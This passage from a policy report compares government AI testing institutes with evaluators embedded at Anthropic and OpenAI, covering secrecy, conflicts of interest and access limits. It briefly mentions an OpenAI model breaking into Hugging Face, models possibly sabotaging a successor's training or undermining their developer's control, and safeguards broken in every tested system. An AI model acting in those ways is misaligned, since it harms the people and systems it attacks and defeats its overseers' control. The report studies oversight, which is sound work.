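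Hickok objects that the order keeps nearly everything else secret. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She argues that freedom of information requests could not reveal the criteria or the results. Smaller companies and academic researchers would not know where the threshold for a dangerous model lies or whether officials apply it consistently. Even a developer's own engineers might not know how their model scored if they lacked security clearance. Many of the people who protect power companies and hospitals from attack would not know either, although they would need the warning most.

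The British reports show a workable middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. The institute's account of Mythos Preview let readers judge how worried to be without giving criminals a usable exploit. The American centre could publish similar accounts of its unclassified tests, and a short public summary of the classified ones would at least show whether the results were getting worse.

### Dependence on the companies

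Even without political pressure, testers may go easy on a company because they want access to its next model. Many also know people at the companies or may want to work there, and the companies know far more about their own models than outside testers do. Even an honest tester may favor a company by choosing the gentler of two fair descriptions of a result.

Critics have some reason to worry about Britain, where the government sought AI companies as investors and partners while its staff tested their products. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on using AI in public services and other shared projects, and it announced the Anthropic agreement on the day the institute changed its name. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were also among those backing the institute's fund for alignment research.

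The institute's early reports were also cautious. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models under colour code names, so readers could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards. By 2026 it was naming models in its reports on cyberattacks. That is an improvement, but a report that a model can complete a 32-step attack may embarrass its developer less than a report that anyone can get past its safeguards, and may even help advertise the model.

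Other evidence, however, suggests that the institute is willing to criticise developers. It said publicly that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, which no developer would want its customers to read. Its directors' letter to the prime minister was just as blunt about current safety techniques. But these findings were about the industry as a whole, and criticising the industry is easier than criticising a single company whose next model is due soon.

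The American record is harder to interpret. The centre's harshest public reports concern Chinese developers, which give it no special access. Dependence on American companies would produce this pattern, but the administration also asked for it, and the reports alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be to compare what the staff privately told OpenAI or Anthropic with what they later published about the same model, but outsiders cannot make that comparison.

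Government testers have one advantage over many private ones. Taxpayers pay their salaries, so a company can't cut their pay, though it can still withhold its next model from them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might reveal more than the tests governments usually run. External testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the most serious risks, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, could arise during that time.

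Apollo, a firm that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, adds that safety depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model. A tester who sees only the model can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every use or how staff respond to an alarm. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the incident. For checking procedures and earlier versions of a model, outside evaluators with good access could be more useful than a government institute with a short window before release.

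In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an American nonprofit, company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as employee-like and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

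METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the subject the British directors wrote to Burnham about later that month. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

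METR also had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they knew how much was missing. The American centre has published no comparable account of what it leaves out.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also study some of OpenAI's private tests of deception and manipulation.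 OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but noted that Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September.

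Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project: six people will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo had secured the right to explain such limits publicly, which may prove as valuable here as the access.

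| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | The government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Employee-like access, including internal tools | A few models and selected internal tests | Training, testing and internal use, within limits | Models that developers agree to share, sometimes without safeguards |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months | Varies, often a short period before release |
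| What they can publish | Conclusions without a veto, but with redactions | Results on released models only, with redactions | Public reports, including the limits on access | In Britain, reports on leading models; in the US, none on leading American models since June |
| Who can stop the work | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | The developer or the government |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

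Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, and METR's right to disclose redactions addresses part of the complaint. The point about revocation still stands and applies to government testers too, except that a government can change the law to require access. The European Commission can already demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

### What only a government can do

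Nonprofits may now be better placed than the American centre to inform the public about leading American models. One of them, METR, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the centre's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. If all that matters is hiring engineers and running good tests, the expertise does not have to be in government.

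A nonprofit can't give its staff access to classified intelligence, and it may be an easier target for foreign spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Governments suffer break-ins too, but they have intelligence agencies to help protect their most sensitive work.

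A government can also act on what it learns by warning hospitals, investigating a crime, changing the law or taking up a dispute with another government. A nonprofit would have had little standing to object when the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers. The parliamentary committee also argues that a government that answers to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. An evaluator such as METR can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, but it has no electoral mandate to decide what chance is tolerable.

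Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way to combine the two kinds of expertise. The British institute could help set requirements for private testing firms, and the national accreditation service could certify those that met them. Ministers would have to widen the institute's mission, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. But the institute would then have useful work even if developers withheld their models again.

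Government specialists could also read what outside evaluators are not allowed to publish. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence because competitors might use it. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from officials who do not build AI models and already handle secrets. Under its published terms, Transluce sends its unredacted report to OpenAI's own overseers, with no provision for a government to see it. A law could require companies to share such reports with a public institute, whose staff could then check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions.
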